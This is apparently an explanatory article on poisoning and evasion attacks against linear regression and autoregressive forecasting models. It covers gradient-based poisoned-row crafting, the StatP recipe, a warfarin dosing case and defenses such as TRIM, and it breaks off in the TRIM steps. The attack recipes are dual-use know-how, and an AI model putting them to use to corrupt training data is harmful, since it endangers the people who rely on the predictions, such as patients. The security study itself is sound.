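# Data poisoning of regression and autoregressive models, and how it differs from test-time evasion

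## Two ways to attack a model that predicts numbers

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker changes, adds or removes training data so that the learned model is wrong in a way the attacker wants. In an evasion attack, an attacker changes an input to a trained model so that its prediction on that input is wrong. Researchers have probably studied these attacks less than they should have for models that predict numbers. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* that such models monitor aircraft engines and help manage hedge funds, often using data from suppliers or sensors that are not fully trusted.

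### Regression and autoregression

A regression model predicts a number, called the response, from other values, called features. For a house, the response might be the sale price and the features its floor area and age. The training data is then a table with one row per house sold. A linear model multiplies each feature by a coefficient and adds up the results, plus a constant $b$:

$$f(x) = w^\top x + b.$$

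The residual of a row is the observed response minus the model's prediction for that row. The average of the squared residuals over $n$ rows is the mean squared error, or MSE, the usual measure of how badly a regression model does:

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(y_i - f(x_i)\bigr)^2.$$

Because the MSE squares each residual, one residual of 10 adds as much to the sum as a hundred residuals of 1. A single outlying row can therefore move the minimum-MSE fit a long way.

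Ordinary least squares (OLS) picks the coefficients that make the MSE on the training data as small as possible:

$$\min_{w,b}\ \text{MSE}.$$

Ridge regression adds a penalty on the squares of the coefficients, with a weight $\lambda$ that the modeler sets:

$$\min_{w,b}\ \text{MSE} + \lambda\sum_j w_j^2.$$

LASSO penalizes their absolute values instead, which tends to set some of them to exactly zero:

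$$\min_{w,b}\ \text{MSE} + \lambda\sum_j |w_j|.$$

Both penalties keep coefficients small, so that the model does not chase the noise in its training rows.

An autoregressive model of order $d$ predicts the next value of a time series from its last $d$ values (the word also describes language models, which are a different subject). Leaving out the constant, the formula is

$$x_t = \theta_1 x_{t-1} + \theta_2 x_{t-2} + \dots + \theta_d x_{t-d}.$$

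This is linear regression again, with both the features and the responses taken from the series. To build the training set, the forecaster slides a window along the history. Each run of $d$ consecutive values becomes the features of one row, and the next value becomes its response. OLS then applies unchanged. To forecast more than one step ahead, the forecaster treats each prediction as an observation and uses it to predict the next value.

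### Goals, knowledge and budgets

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts attacks partly by whether they happen during training or deployment and partly by the attacker's goal. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes two goals for poisoning regression models. An availability attack raises errors on inputs in general, until the model is useless to everyone. An integrity attack changes predictions only on inputs the attacker has chosen, which makes it harder to notice from average accuracy. A backdoor is a type of integrity attack in which poisoning plants a behavior that appears only when a later input contains a certain pattern. The attacker therefore needs access to both the training data and the inputs.

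NIST classifies evasion as an integrity attack. When a model predicts numbers, the attacker's goal can be described more precisely, because an error has a size and a direction. *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts* (2023) therefore divides evasion attacks on regression into three types. An untargeted attack drives the prediction away from the truth, but may produce a forecast so odd that an operator notices. A semi-targeted attack also drives the prediction away from the truth, but keeps it within upper and lower limits. A targeted attack moves the prediction as close as possible to a particular false value.

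Attacks are usually classed as white-box or black-box by how much the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the training data, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. Few real attackers know this much, but the assumption gives the worst case a defender might face. Definitions of "black-box" vary, so a black-box result in one paper may assume a far better-informed attacker than a black-box result in another. NIST uses the term for an attacker with next to no knowledge of the system, who can perhaps only send queries and read the answers. Jagielski and colleagues use it for an attacker who lacks the real training set and the trained parameters but knows the features and the learning algorithm, and can collect a substitute dataset to practice on, which NIST would call gray-box.

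The budget is what the attacker can change. In poisoning, it is normally the number of rows, $p$, added to $n$ honest ones. The poisoning rate is the share of the whole training set that the attacker controls, $p/(n+p)$, though some papers report the ratio $p/n$ instead. With 100 honest rows and 25 poisoned ones, the poisoning rate is 20% and the ratio is 25%. (Jagielski and colleagues define both, but their text prints the rate as $n/N$, evidently a slip for $p/N$, where $N$ is the total number of rows.) The values are normally limited too. Jagielski and colleagues scale every feature and response to lie between 0 and 1 and restrict the attacker to that range, because a basic check would catch a value such as a floor area of minus ten million.

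Researchers disagree about what poisoning rate is realistic. Jagielski and colleagues note that earlier work rarely went above 20%, on the grounds that an attacker can control only a few participants in a crowd or a few packets on a network. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues think larger shares are plausible when the data comes from sensors. Organizations tend to buy these devices from a handful of suppliers, so one vulnerability can let an attacker compromise many of them with little extra effort. Their argument seems right for a fleet of identical meters, but much less so for hospital records entered by hand.

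An evasion budget limits how far each input may move, how many inputs may move, or both. In *INTARG*, Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues (2026) attacked a neural network that forecasts household electricity use from a rolling window of recent readings. Their attacker knew the model but could not change its parameters or training data, and altered fewer than 10% of the time steps. The forecasting error rose by a factor of up to 2.42. The team measured the error under attack only at the altered steps, so this figure does not show the loss of accuracy over the whole stream.

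### The two attacks as optimization problems

Evasion is the simpler problem to write down. The attacker has an input $x$ whose true response is $y$, and looks for the change $\delta$, of size at most $\varepsilon$, that makes the squared error largest:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \bigl(y - f(x+\delta;\theta)\bigr)^2.$$

The parameters $\theta$ are constants here. Nothing the attacker does to $x$ alters them. For a linear model with coefficients $\beta$ the answer even has a closed form, which Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, use throughout their analysis. The largest squared error is

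$$\bigl(|y - x^\top\beta| + \varepsilon\|\beta\|_*\bigr)^2.$$

In a linear model with coefficients $\beta$, changing the input by $\delta$ shifts the prediction by $\delta^\top\beta$, whatever the original input $x$ was. If the size of $\delta$ is at most $\varepsilon$, the largest possible shift is $\varepsilon\|\beta\|_*$, where the dual norm $\|\beta\|_*$ depends on how that size is measured. The attacker shifts the prediction further in the direction it was already wrong. If each feature may move by at most $\varepsilon$, the dual norm is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. For example, if the coefficients are 2 and −3 and the attacker can move each feature by 0.1, the largest shift is $0.1 \times (2 + 3) = 0.5$. A defender who knows the coefficients can calculate this worst case before any attack.

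Poisoning has no such shortcut in general. The attacker chooses a set of rows $D_p$, the victim trains on the honest rows $D_{\text{tr}}$ together with $D_p$, and only then does the attacker find out how much harm the rows have done. Jagielski and colleagues write it as

$$\max_{D_p}\ W(D', \theta^\star)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta^\star \in \arg\min_\theta\ L(D_{\text{tr}}\cup D_p,\ \theta).$$

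The first part is the attacker's objective, where $W$ is the trained model's error on data $D'$ that contains no poison. For an availability attack, $D'$ is a representative sample of clean data, and for an integrity attack it holds only the inputs the attacker cares about. The second part is the victim's training, where $L$ is the training loss, for example the ridge formula above, and $\theta^\star$ denotes the parameters that minimize it. If the attacker alters or deletes existing rows instead of adding new ones, the altered table replaces $D_{\text{tr}}\cup D_p$.

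This is a bilevel problem, one optimization with another inside it. The poisoned rows affect $W$ only through $\theta^\star$, so to judge a candidate set of rows the attacker has to know how the victim's training would respond to it. Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026), in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, show one way to remove the inner problem. They study logistic regression, a classifier closely related to linear regression, with a ridge penalty. The penalty guarantees that training has exactly one solution, so they can replace the inner minimization with an equation that sets the gradient of the loss to zero. The resulting single optimization problem is still hard, because the attacker's feature values multiply the coefficients that depend on them. Costa and colleagues report that an earlier exact method for ridge regression could find a provably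 best attack only on toy examples. Practical attacks mostly follow gradients to a good set of rows, without proving that no other set would harm the victim more.

### One altered value, worked through

A series of four numbers is enough to show both attacks. Take 4, 2, 1, 0.5 and an autoregressive model of order 1 with no constant, so that the forecast is a single coefficient $\theta$ times the latest value. The history gives three training rows: 4 followed by 2, 2 followed by 1, and 1 followed by 0.5. With one feature and no constant, OLS divides the sum of feature times response by the sum of squared features:

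$$\theta = \frac{4\cdot 2 + 2\cdot 1 + 1\cdot 0.5}{4^2+2^2+1^2} = \frac{10.5}{21} = 0.5.$$

The next forecast is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Now an attacker changes the last value from 0.5 to 1.5.

Suppose first that the model is fixed, with a coefficient of 0.5. The forecast becomes 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75, three times what it should be. This is evasion, and the error matches the closed form, since raising the input by 1 raises the forecast by the coefficient, 0.5. If the forecaster looks several steps ahead, the error carries through, and the forecasts are 0.75, 0.375, 0.1875 instead of 0.25, 0.125, 0.0625. But once the true next value, 0.25, replaces 1.5 as the input, the following forecast is 0.125, which is correct. In a model of order $d$, the false value would leave the input window after $d$ steps.

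Suppose instead that the forecaster retrains on the altered series. The third row now has 1 followed by 1.5, and the coefficient becomes

$$\theta = \frac{8+2+1.5}{21} = \frac{11.5}{21} \approx 0.548.$$

This is poisoning. If the series later jumps legitimately to 100, the model forecasts 54.8 where the clean model would have forecast 50, even though the attacker did not alter the 100. Every later forecast is also about 9.5% too high until someone retrains the model on clean data.

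If the forecaster retrains and then also forecasts from the altered series, both effects arrive together: 0.548 × 1.5 ≈ 0.82.

| | Coefficient | Next forecast | Forecast from a later, honest 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.5 | 0.25 | 50 |
| Fixed model, altered input | 0.5 | 0.75 | 50 |
| Retrained on altered series, true last value as input | 0.548 | 0.27 | 54.8 |
| Retrained on altered series, altered input | 0.548 | 0.82 | 54.8 |

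The false input causes most of the damage to the next forecast, and the false coefficient adds little. In the forecast from 100, all of the damage comes from the false coefficient.

Retraining alone does not fix the model. If the forecaster retrains after the true 0.25 arrives but leaves the 1.5 in the history, the training data gains a fourth row, 1.5 followed by 0.25, and the coefficient falls to about 0.511. It stays there as long as the series keeps halving, because the later rows are too small to outweigh the false one. The 1.5 has to leave the training data, either because someone corrects it or because the forecaster trains only on a recent window that no longer includes it.

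The same arithmetic illustrates the bilevel problem. If the attacker changes the last value to $v$, the victim's training gives $\theta = (10+v)/21$, so an attacker who wants a coefficient of 0.6 reports 2.6. If the attacker could alter only the third value, $u$, training would give $\theta = (8+2.5u)/(20+u^2)$, because that value is the response in one row and the feature in the next. This expression peaks at about 0.544, near $u = 2.3$, and then falls, so no value of $u$ produces a coefficient of 0.6. Even with four numbers, the best poison depends on its position in the history.

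In the house-price example, the training table is separate from the form describing a newly listed house, and an attacker might have access to one without the other. A forecaster trains on and predicts from the same series. Today's reading is an input tonight and part of a training row at the next update, so falsifying it may be an evasion attack, a poisoning attack or both, depending on a retraining schedule the attacker may not know. Zanotti (2025), in *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, describes retraining whenever new observations arrive as still common practice. Zanotti also tested ten models on two large retail datasets, with schedules from continuous retraining to none, and found that less frequent retraining maintained accuracy while using less computation. The study does not cover attacks, but it suggests that a forecaster could often wait and check new values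 before training on them. The drawback is that a bad coefficient, once learned, stays in use for longer.

The field uses these terms loosely. *Data Poisoning Attacks against Autoregressive Models* (Alfeld, Zhu and Barford, 2016) presents an attack that falsifies the inputs to a model whose coefficients never change, which is evasion by the definitions above, despite the title. *Attacking Data Transforming Learners at Training Time* (Alfeld, Vartanian and colleagues, 2019) describes that earlier work as a deployment-time attack and computes the training-time attack.

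## Poisoned rows against linear regression

An attacker can approach the bilevel problem by calculating how a small change in one poisoned row affects the trained coefficients, then improving the row step by step. The method comes from two 2015 papers, and Jagielski and colleagues turned it into a set of attacks on regression models.

### Two forerunners

*Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners* (Mei and Zhu, 2015) treats poisoning as a bilevel optimization problem in which the attacker balances how far the learned model is from the one they want against how much data they have to change. One example uses the number of days of ice on Lake Mendota, Wisconsin, in each year from 1900 to 2000. OLS fits a slope of about −0.1 days per year to these 101 values, which indicates a warming trend. The attacker wants to hide the trend by changing the recorded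 counts until the slope is zero.

The attacker needs no gradients here, because OLS coefficients are a linear function of the responses. The best attack depends on how the attacker measures the amount of change. An attacker who minimizes the sum of squared changes alters nearly every count a little, lowering the early ones and raising the late ones. An attacker who minimizes the sum of absolute changes alters only one count, at the end of the series, where it has the most influence on the slope. With a slope of exactly −0.1, by Mei and Zhu's formulas, the first attack changes no count by more than 5 days, while the second adds about 172 days to the count for 2000. Mei and Zhu suggest that analysts check extreme values for tampering, which would catch the second attack but probably not the first.

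Jagielski and colleagues say they were the first to consider poisoning linear regression. The Lake Mendota example came earlier, but its attacker edits existing responses to change one coefficient. Jagielski and colleagues consider an attacker who adds new rows to raise the model's overall error, and they tested the attacks on several real datasets.

They took their baseline from *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?* (2015), in which Xiao, Biggio and colleagues attacked LASSO, ridge regression and the elastic net, which combines the penalties of the other two. Xiao and colleagues used these regression methods as classifiers, to separate malicious PDF files from harmless ones. Adding 75 poisoned files to 300 honest training files (a poisoning rate of 20%) raised LASSO's classification error from 2% to 20%. A rate below 5% was enough to make LASSO's choice of features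 almost random. The attacker optimized the features of each poisoned file but kept its label fixed.

### The gradient of a poisoned row

Suppose the victim trains a ridge model on $N = n+p$ rows, and the attacker wants to improve one poisoned row with features $x_c$ and response $y_c$. The attacker needs the gradient of the clean-data error $W$ with respect to $x_c$. The features $x_c$ affect $W$ only through the model's coefficients $w$ and constant $b$.

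The attacker can replace training, as Costa and colleagues do, with the condition that the gradient of the training loss is zero. For ridge regression, after dividing by 2, this means

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(w^\top x_i + b - y_i\bigr)x_i + \lambda w = 0, \qquad \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(w^\top x_i + b - y_i\bigr) = 0.$$

These are the stationarity conditions. (The papers call them the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker or KKT conditions, a more general set that also covers problems with constraints.) If the attacker moves $x_c$ slightly and the victim retrains, $w$ and $b$ shift so that both equations hold again. Since the left-hand sides stay at zero, their derivatives with respect to $x_c$ must be zero too. Taking those derivatives and collecting the terms gives a linear system:

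$$\begin{bmatrix} S+\lambda I & \mu \\ \mu^\top & 1\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}\partial w/\partial x_c \\ \partial b/\partial x_c\end{bmatrix} = -\frac{1}{N}\begin{bmatrix} x_c w^\top - r_c I \\ w^\top\end{bmatrix}.$$

Here $S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i x_i x_i^\top$, $\mu$ is the average feature vector, $I$ is the identity matrix and $r_c = y_c - f(x_c)$ is the poisoned row's residual. The matrix on the left depends on the whole training table. The right-hand side depends on the poisoned row and the current coefficients, and the factor $1/N$ makes one row count for less in a larger table.

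Solving the system tells the attacker how $w$ and $b$ respond to a small change in $x_c$. The chain rule then gives the gradient:

$$\nabla_{x_c}W = \left(\frac{\partial w}{\partial x_c}\right)^{\!\top}\nabla_w W + \left(\frac{\partial b}{\partial x_c}\right)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial W}{\partial b}.$$

The remaining derivatives are easy. If $W$ is the MSE on $m$ clean rows, then

$$\nabla_w W = \frac{2}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\bigl(f(x_j)-y_j\bigr)x_j, \qquad \frac{\partial W}{\partial b} = \frac{2}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\bigl(f(x_j)-y_j\bigr).$$

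The attack repeats this calculation for each poisoned row. The attacker trains the model on the honest and poisoned rows, computes the gradient for one poisoned row and moves the row in that direction, trying shorter steps if a long one does not raise $W$. If a feature leaves the permitted range, the attacker sets it to the nearest limit. The attacker then retrains the model and moves on to the next row. After the last row, the attacker starts again from the first, stopping when a full pass barely changes $W$.

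The absolute value of a coefficient has no derivative at zero, so for LASSO, Xiao and colleagues take the missing value from the stationarity condition. The penalty also adds nothing to the matrix on the left, because its slope is constant wherever it is defined. The gradient is therefore less reliable when a coefficient is about to reach or leave zero.

The linear system is small for a few hundred features. But *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger, 2020) points out that the time needed to solve it grows with the cube of the number of parameters, so the method is not practical for neural networks with millions of them.

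### Choosing the response as well

A class label offers an attacker few choices, but the response of a regression model can take any value in its range. Jagielski and colleagues therefore optimize $y_c$ together with $x_c$. The matrix on the left stays the same, and the right-hand side for $y_c$ is simply

$$\frac{1}{N}\begin{bmatrix} x_c \\ 1\end{bmatrix}.$$

For OLS and ridge regression, the most damaging value of a poisoned row's response $y_c$ is always at one end of its range. If the row's features stay fixed, each trained coefficient changes linearly with $y_c$. The MSE on clean data is then a parabola in $y_c$ that opens upward, so it is largest at an endpoint. The most damaging feature values need not be at the ends of their ranges.

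Gradient methods also need initial poisoned rows, which Jagielski and colleagues make by copying random clean rows and changing their responses in one of two ways. Inverse flipping replaces a response $y$ with $1-y$, so 0.3 becomes 0.7. Boundary flipping rounds $1-y$ to 0 or 1, so 0.3 becomes 1.

They also try two objectives for the attacker. One is the loss on the honest training rows, including the model's penalty, which requires no extra data. The other is the MSE on a separate validation set of clean rows. Their baseline, adapted from Xiao and colleagues, uses inverse flipping and the training loss, and optimizes only the features. They use the name OptP for whichever combination performs best on each model and dataset.

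A small example shows why the response matters. Four honest rows have features 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and each response is half the feature. Fitting a single coefficient with no constant gives a clean coefficient of 0.5. The attacker then adds one row, which starts as a copy of the third honest row, for a poisoning rate of 20%.

| Poisoned row | Feature | Response | Coefficient | MSE on honest rows |
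|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.500 | 0 |
| Inverse flipping | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.654 | 0.0071 |
| Inverse flipping, then optimize the feature | 0.534 | 0.7 | 0.656 | 0.0073 |
| Boundary flipping | 0.6 | 1 | 0.769 | 0.0217 |
| Optimize the feature and the response | 0.649 | 1 | 0.770 | 0.0219 |
| Feature and response both at 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.727 | 0.0155 |

Optimizing the feature alone has almost no effect on the error here. Optimizing the response as well triples the error, but boundary flipping raises it nearly as much before any optimization. The best feature value for the attacker is about 0.65, in the middle of the range. Moving it to 1 reduces the damage by about 30%.

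### How the row moves

For OLS, any linear fit's MSE on the honest training rows equals the clean model's MSE plus the average squared gap between the two models' predictions on those rows. An attacker who raises this error therefore pushes the poisoned fit away from the clean one. Jagielski and colleagues use this fact to simplify the gradients.

Write $w_0$ for the clean coefficients and $g_c$ for the poisoned model's prediction at $x_c$ minus the clean model's. If the poisoned rows do not much change the averages $S$ and $\mu$, the linear system gives approximately

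$$\frac{\partial W}{\partial y_c} \approx \frac{2}{N}\,g_c, \qquad \nabla_{x_c}W \approx \frac{2}{N}\bigl[-g_c\,w + r_c\,(w-w_0)\bigr].$$

(Jagielski and colleagues print the second bracket as $g_c(w_0-2w)$. That follows only if the poisoned response lies on the clean line, and in the example above it would move the boundary-flipped row the wrong way. The attack itself uses the full linear system, so this slip should not affect it.)

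Suppose the poisoned fit is already above the clean fit at $x_c$. The attacker then raises $y_c, which pulls the poisoned fit up further. The term $-g_c w$ moves the features toward values where the current prediction is lower. Together, these two changes move the row directly away from the fitted line, at a right angle to it. The last term moves the features in the direction the coefficients have changed. If the row lies above the line and a coefficient has already risen, the attacker increases that feature in the poisoned row, which tends to raise the coefficient more.

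The updates therefore tend to push the fit further in whichever direction it has already moved. The starting point matters because rows that initially push the fit upward may never switch to pushing it downward, even if that would do more harm.

### StatP

The gradient attack needs a training set to practice on and repeated retraining. Jagielski and colleagues also propose a quicker method, StatP, which uses only the mean and covariance of the training data and queries to the trained model:

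1. Draw feature values from a multivariate normal distribution with the estimated mean and covariance.
2. Round every feature to 0 or 1, the corners of the permitted range.
3. Ask the model for its prediction at that corner, and set the response to whichever of 0 and 1 is further away.

StatP requires querying the model, so it is most plausible against one that is already in use and due for retraining. Müller and colleagues object that many attackers who can contribute data will not be able to query the model.

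StatP samples rows from a distribution with the same mean and covariance as the training data, then rounds every value to a limit of the range, which changes both the mean and the covariance. Jagielski and colleagues describe the rows as inliers because of the distribution they are sampled from. Müller and colleagues describe the finished rows as a few isolated clusters of extreme values, in places where real rows rarely occur, which seems more accurate.

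The contrast is weaker for some features. Jagielski and colleagues encoded categories such as a patient's genotype or a house's roof type by giving each possible value its own column, containing 0 or 1, so an extreme value in one of these columns is normal. However, rounding the columns separately can produce an abnormal combination, such as a house with no roof type. For floor area or age, a large group of rows at the exact minimum or maximum should stand out. Jagielski and colleagues use the word "inlier" to explain why older outlier-removal methods failed against their attacks.

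StatP also depends on the model being linear. When Müller and colleagues poisoned a neural network at a rate of 10%, its MSE rose only from 0.051 to 0.055. A flexible model can fit the poisoned clusters in the corners and still fit the clean data elsewhere.

### Results on health, loan and house data

Jagielski and colleagues tested the attacks on three prediction tasks: a patient's dose of the blood thinner warfarin, the interest rate on a peer-to-peer loan and the sale price of a house. They used 1,400 records from each dataset, split equally among training, validation and testing. They varied the poisoning rate from 4% to 20% in steps of four percentage points and averaged the results over five runs.

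These training sets are small for their number of features. A third of 1,400 rows is about 467, and the house data has 275 features after preparation, so a model has fewer than two clean rows per feature. Poisoned rows probably have more influence here than they would with thousands of rows per feature.

The house data gave the largest improvement over the baseline. Under LASSO at a 20% poisoning rate, the choices compared as follows:

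| Starting rule | What the attacker optimizes | Where the attacker measures harm | Test MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse flipping (baseline) | Features | Training rows | 0.054 |
| Boundary flipping | Features | Training rows | 0.172 |
| Inverse flipping | Features and response | Training rows | 0.052 |
| Boundary flipping | Features and response | Training rows | 0.172 |
| Inverse flipping | Features and response | Validation rows | 0.369 |

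The last attack produced an MSE of 0.369, which is 6.83 times the baseline's. It reached this level at a 12% poisoning rate, and adding more rows made no difference. The poisoned model was worse than a constant guess of 0.5, which could not have an MSE above 0.25 because the target values lie between 0 and 1.

This table only partly supports the claim by Jagielski and colleagues that jointly optimizing features and responses is a major improvement. When harm was measured on the training rows, optimizing the response added nothing under either starting rule. The large gain came from combining it with the validation objective. With so many features per row, error on the training rows may have been a poor guide to error on new houses.

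The gains were smaller elsewhere. For LASSO on the loan data, the best attack reached an MSE of 0.0376, compared with 0.027 for the baseline. The clean model already fitted the loan data badly because interest rates do not depend linearly on the features. Jagielski and colleagues suggest that poisoning does less additional harm in such cases because the clean rows are already scattered far from the fit.

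The largest increase over an unpoisoned model in any of the experiments was a factor of 155.7. This figure and the factor of 6.83 are both best cases for the attacker, and OptP was the most effective of several recipes tested. An attacker with good validation data could run the same comparison before choosing which rows to submit, but one without such data might pick a weaker recipe.

On machines with 32 cores, OptP took an average of 337 seconds to poison ridge regression on the house data and 408 seconds for LASSO. StatP took about a tenth of a second. StatP was usually less effective than OptP, but roughly matched it for ridge regression on the health and loan data, and outperformed it by 11% for LASSO on the loan data. On a set of PDF files similar to the one Xiao and colleagues used, StatP outperformed both gradient attacks by 40% for ridge regression.

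StatP sometimes does more damage than OptP, even though OptP has more information and could in principle choose the same rows. OptP's gradient search can therefore stop well short of the worst case. Its results are a lower bound on the worst damage that a given number of rows can do, so a defense that withstands OptP may still fail against a stronger attack. Global optimization, which Costa and colleagues apply to logistic regression, could close the gap between the attack found and the worst case.

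Later researchers have changed the objective. Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience*, maximize a loss over both the poisoned and the honest rows. They report MSEs from slightly above OptP's to about four times as high at a 20% poisoning rate. But a poisoned row can raise this objective just by lying far from the line, even if it barely affects predictions for honest inputs, so a higher value doesn't necessarily mean a more harmful model.

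*Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions* (2026) studies a problem where counting the added rows makes more sense. A line predicts each key's position in a sorted list. Inserting one key raises the position of every larger key by one, so the attacker changes many honest responses by adding one key.

### Attacks built on substitute data

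Jagielski and colleagues tested whether an attacker needs the victim's exact training set by optimizing poisoned rows against a substitute training set and then adding them to the real one. They compared the resulting MSE with that of an attack built on the real data, using the OptP and StatP attacks against ridge and LASSO regression on all three datasets.

The transferred attack produced between 0.89 and 1.30 times the original attack's MSE in ten of the twelve combinations. The two exceptions were both OptP on the house data, where the ratio was 0.48 against ridge regression and 1.78 against LASSO.

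An attacker with substitute data could do better than one with the real training set because the search finds only a local optimum and the attacker's objective only approximates the error on the test rows. With a perfect optimizer and an accurate measure of test error, an attacker with the real training set would do at least as well. With only five runs, the difference could also be due to chance. The house results are best read as unstable, but the others are good evidence that keeping the exact training rows secret offers little protection.

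Xiao and colleagues had also found no substantial difference between using real and substitute training data for PDF files, but their substitute files came from the same collection as the real ones. An attacker whose substitute data described houses in another city, or patients in another country, might do worse.

### The warfarin case

An MSE is hard to interpret, so Jagielski and colleagues expressed the health results as warfarin doses. The full dataset covers 5,700 patients and includes demographic information, other medicines and variants of two genes that affect the response to warfarin. For each patient, they compared the weekly dose predicted by the clean model with the dose predicted after an OptP attack at a 20% poisoning rate.

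| Share of patients | Change in predicted dose, ridge | Change in predicted dose, LASSO |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | at least 31.5% | at least 37.2% |
| 75% | at least 87.5% | at least 93.5% |
| 50% | at least 151.0% | at least 139.3% |
| 25% | at least 274.2% | at least 224.1% |
| 10% | at least 459.6% | at least 358.9% |

Jagielski and colleagues report these figures as quantiles in their table but call some of them averages in their text. For example, they write that half of patients' doses change "by an average of 139.31%". That is the smallest change within the more affected half, so the average for that half must be higher. They also highlight LASSO in the text, although the median change was larger under ridge regression. At a poisoning rate of 8%, half of patients' doses still changed by at least 75%.

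The table gives changes as absolute values, so it does not show how many doses rose and how many fell. A positive dose that falls by more than 100% becomes negative, so a 139% change to a dose of 30 mg a week gives either about 72 mg or about −12 mg. For at least half of the patients, the poisoned model either more than doubled the dose or recommended a negative one. A simple range check would catch the negative doses and many of the highest ones.

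The study compares the outputs of two models, with no clinician involved, so it does not show that poisoned data would change the doses patients take. In practice, doctors adjust warfarin doses using a blood test called the international normalized ratio, or INR, which measures how slowly the blood clots. The models predict only a starting dose, according to *A Computer-Aided System for Determining the Application Range* (2019). Later INR readings improve dose estimates. In *Evaluating the Effect of Longitudinal Dose and INR Data* (2021), 75% of estimates counted as ideal when a model used a patient's history of INR readings, compared with 55% for a baseline method of revising doses.

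Not every dosing model learns from new data. The warfarin clinical dosing algorithm used as a baseline in *Estimation of Warfarin Dosage with Reinforcement Learning* (2021) is a linear formula with predetermined weights. False patient records submitted today cannot change those weights unless researchers refit the formula. The false records would have to be in the data used for a fit and pass any checks the researchers made.

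One contributor would also have difficulty reaching a rate of 20%. Müller and colleagues note that 59 contributors built the international warfarin dataset, each supplying 1.7% of the data on average. An attacker would need to control about twelve times that share.

Müller and colleagues tested a poisoning rate of 2%. Their attack, called Flip, doesn't require the attacker to know the victim's model. The attacker selects the rows of a substitute dataset whose responses can be moved furthest, then moves those responses to the opposite end of the range and leaves the features unchanged. Across seven types of model that predict patients' doses, the median increase in the average absolute dosing error was 29%. The number of patients whose predicted dose was within 20% of the correct one fell by a median of 21%.

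These effects are much smaller than those in the OptP experiment but perhaps more worrying, because one contributor could plausibly supply that many rows and many of the resulting errors might look like ordinary bad predictions. Warfarin has a small margin for dosing error even at the start of treatment, since too much can cause bleeding and too little can allow clots to form.

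## TRIM and the defenses that discard suspicious rows

A defender who suspects that some training rows are false can try to fit the model to the others. But the defender needs a good fit to see which rows deviate from it, and getting that fit requires knowing which rows to leave out.

A poisoned row can pull the fitted line so close to itself that some honest rows have larger residuals, an effect statisticians call masking. Suppose five honest rows have the features 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 and a response of 0, and one poisoned row has a feature of 10 and a response of 10. The honest rows alone give a flat line, but OLS with a constant fits all six rows with a slope of about 1.05. The poisoned row then has an absolute residual of only 1.32, while the honest rows at 0 and 4 have absolute residuals of 1.84 and 2.37. A defender who discards the row with the largest absolute residual therefore removes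 an honest one.

### Why older defenses failed

Jagielski and colleagues tested several existing defenses against OptP, their strongest gradient attack.

Huber regression squares small residuals, as OLS does, but counts large ones only in proportion to their size. In scikit-learn, the library used in the tests, *sklearn.linear_model.HuberRegressor* sets the boundary between small and large relative to an estimate of the data's spread. Huber regression limits the pull of a large residual, but not the leverage of a row whose features lie far from the others. In the six-row example, minimizing absolute errors gives a slope of 1.25, which is worse than OLS. The line with that slope passes through the poisoned row and the honest row at 2, and its total absolute error is 7.5. The flat line's total is 10, all of it at the poisoned row. Huber regression with a fixed boundary of 1 gives a slope of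 about 1.11, between those of OLS and the least-absolute-error line.

RANSAC, short for random sample consensus, fits the model to a random sample of rows and counts how many rows lie far from that fit. If there are too many, it draws another sample. This works well on the six rows, because ten of the fifteen possible pairs contain no poisoned row, and each of those gives the flat line. Larger samples are much less likely to be clean. With 467 clean rows and 117 poisoned ones, roughly the largest attack in the 2018 tests, a sample of 25 rows is clean about once in 300 draws. A sample large enough to determine the coefficients of the house data's 275 features would practically never be clean.

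RONI, or Reject On Negative Impact, comes from spam filtering. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked a filter with messages that contained an entire dictionary. After training on those messages as spam, the filter treated ordinary words as signs of spam, and 101 such messages in a training set of 10,000 made it useless. RONI trains the filter with and without a message, and rejects the message if it makes the filter much worse on a validation sample.

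Unlike an email with 98,568 words, one poisoned row among several hundred usually has no visible effect, particularly when a hundred other poisoned rows remain in the table. The validation sample may also be poisoned. If all six rows in the example serve as the validation sample, removing the poisoned row raises the MSE from 2.2 to 16.7, so RONI would keep the row.

The results for ridge regression on the house data show how badly this can go:

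| Defense | MSE, as a multiple of the unpoisoned model's |
|---|---|
| None | 60 |
| Huber regression | about 198 |
| RANSAC | 4.7 |
| RONI | about 71 |

Huber regression and RONI were worse than no defense. Huber regression may have done badly partly because of its penalty on large coefficients, which has a large effect with so many features. Jagielski and colleagues tried five settings of the boundary between squared and linear loss and kept the best, but they do not describe tuning the penalty. They also tried an older method designed for adversarial data, which assumes that the features are uncorrelated. Its MSE was up to 63,087 times that of the undefended model, and they left it out of their graphs.

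They attribute these failures to poisoned rows resembling honest ones, while the older methods look for outliers. That may be part of the explanation, but leverage, masking and the number of features seem to matter at least as much. The row at (10, 10) resembles nothing in the honest data, yet it still defeats Huber regression and can get past RONI.

### How TRIM works

Jagielski and colleagues instead proposed a defense called TRIM. The defender has $N$ rows and knows, or assumes, that $n$ of them are unpoisoned.

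1. Pick $n$ rows at random and fit the model to them.
2. Calculate the residual of every row, including those left out, and keep the $n$ rows with the smallest squared residuals.
3. Refit the model to those rows.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the training loss stops falling.

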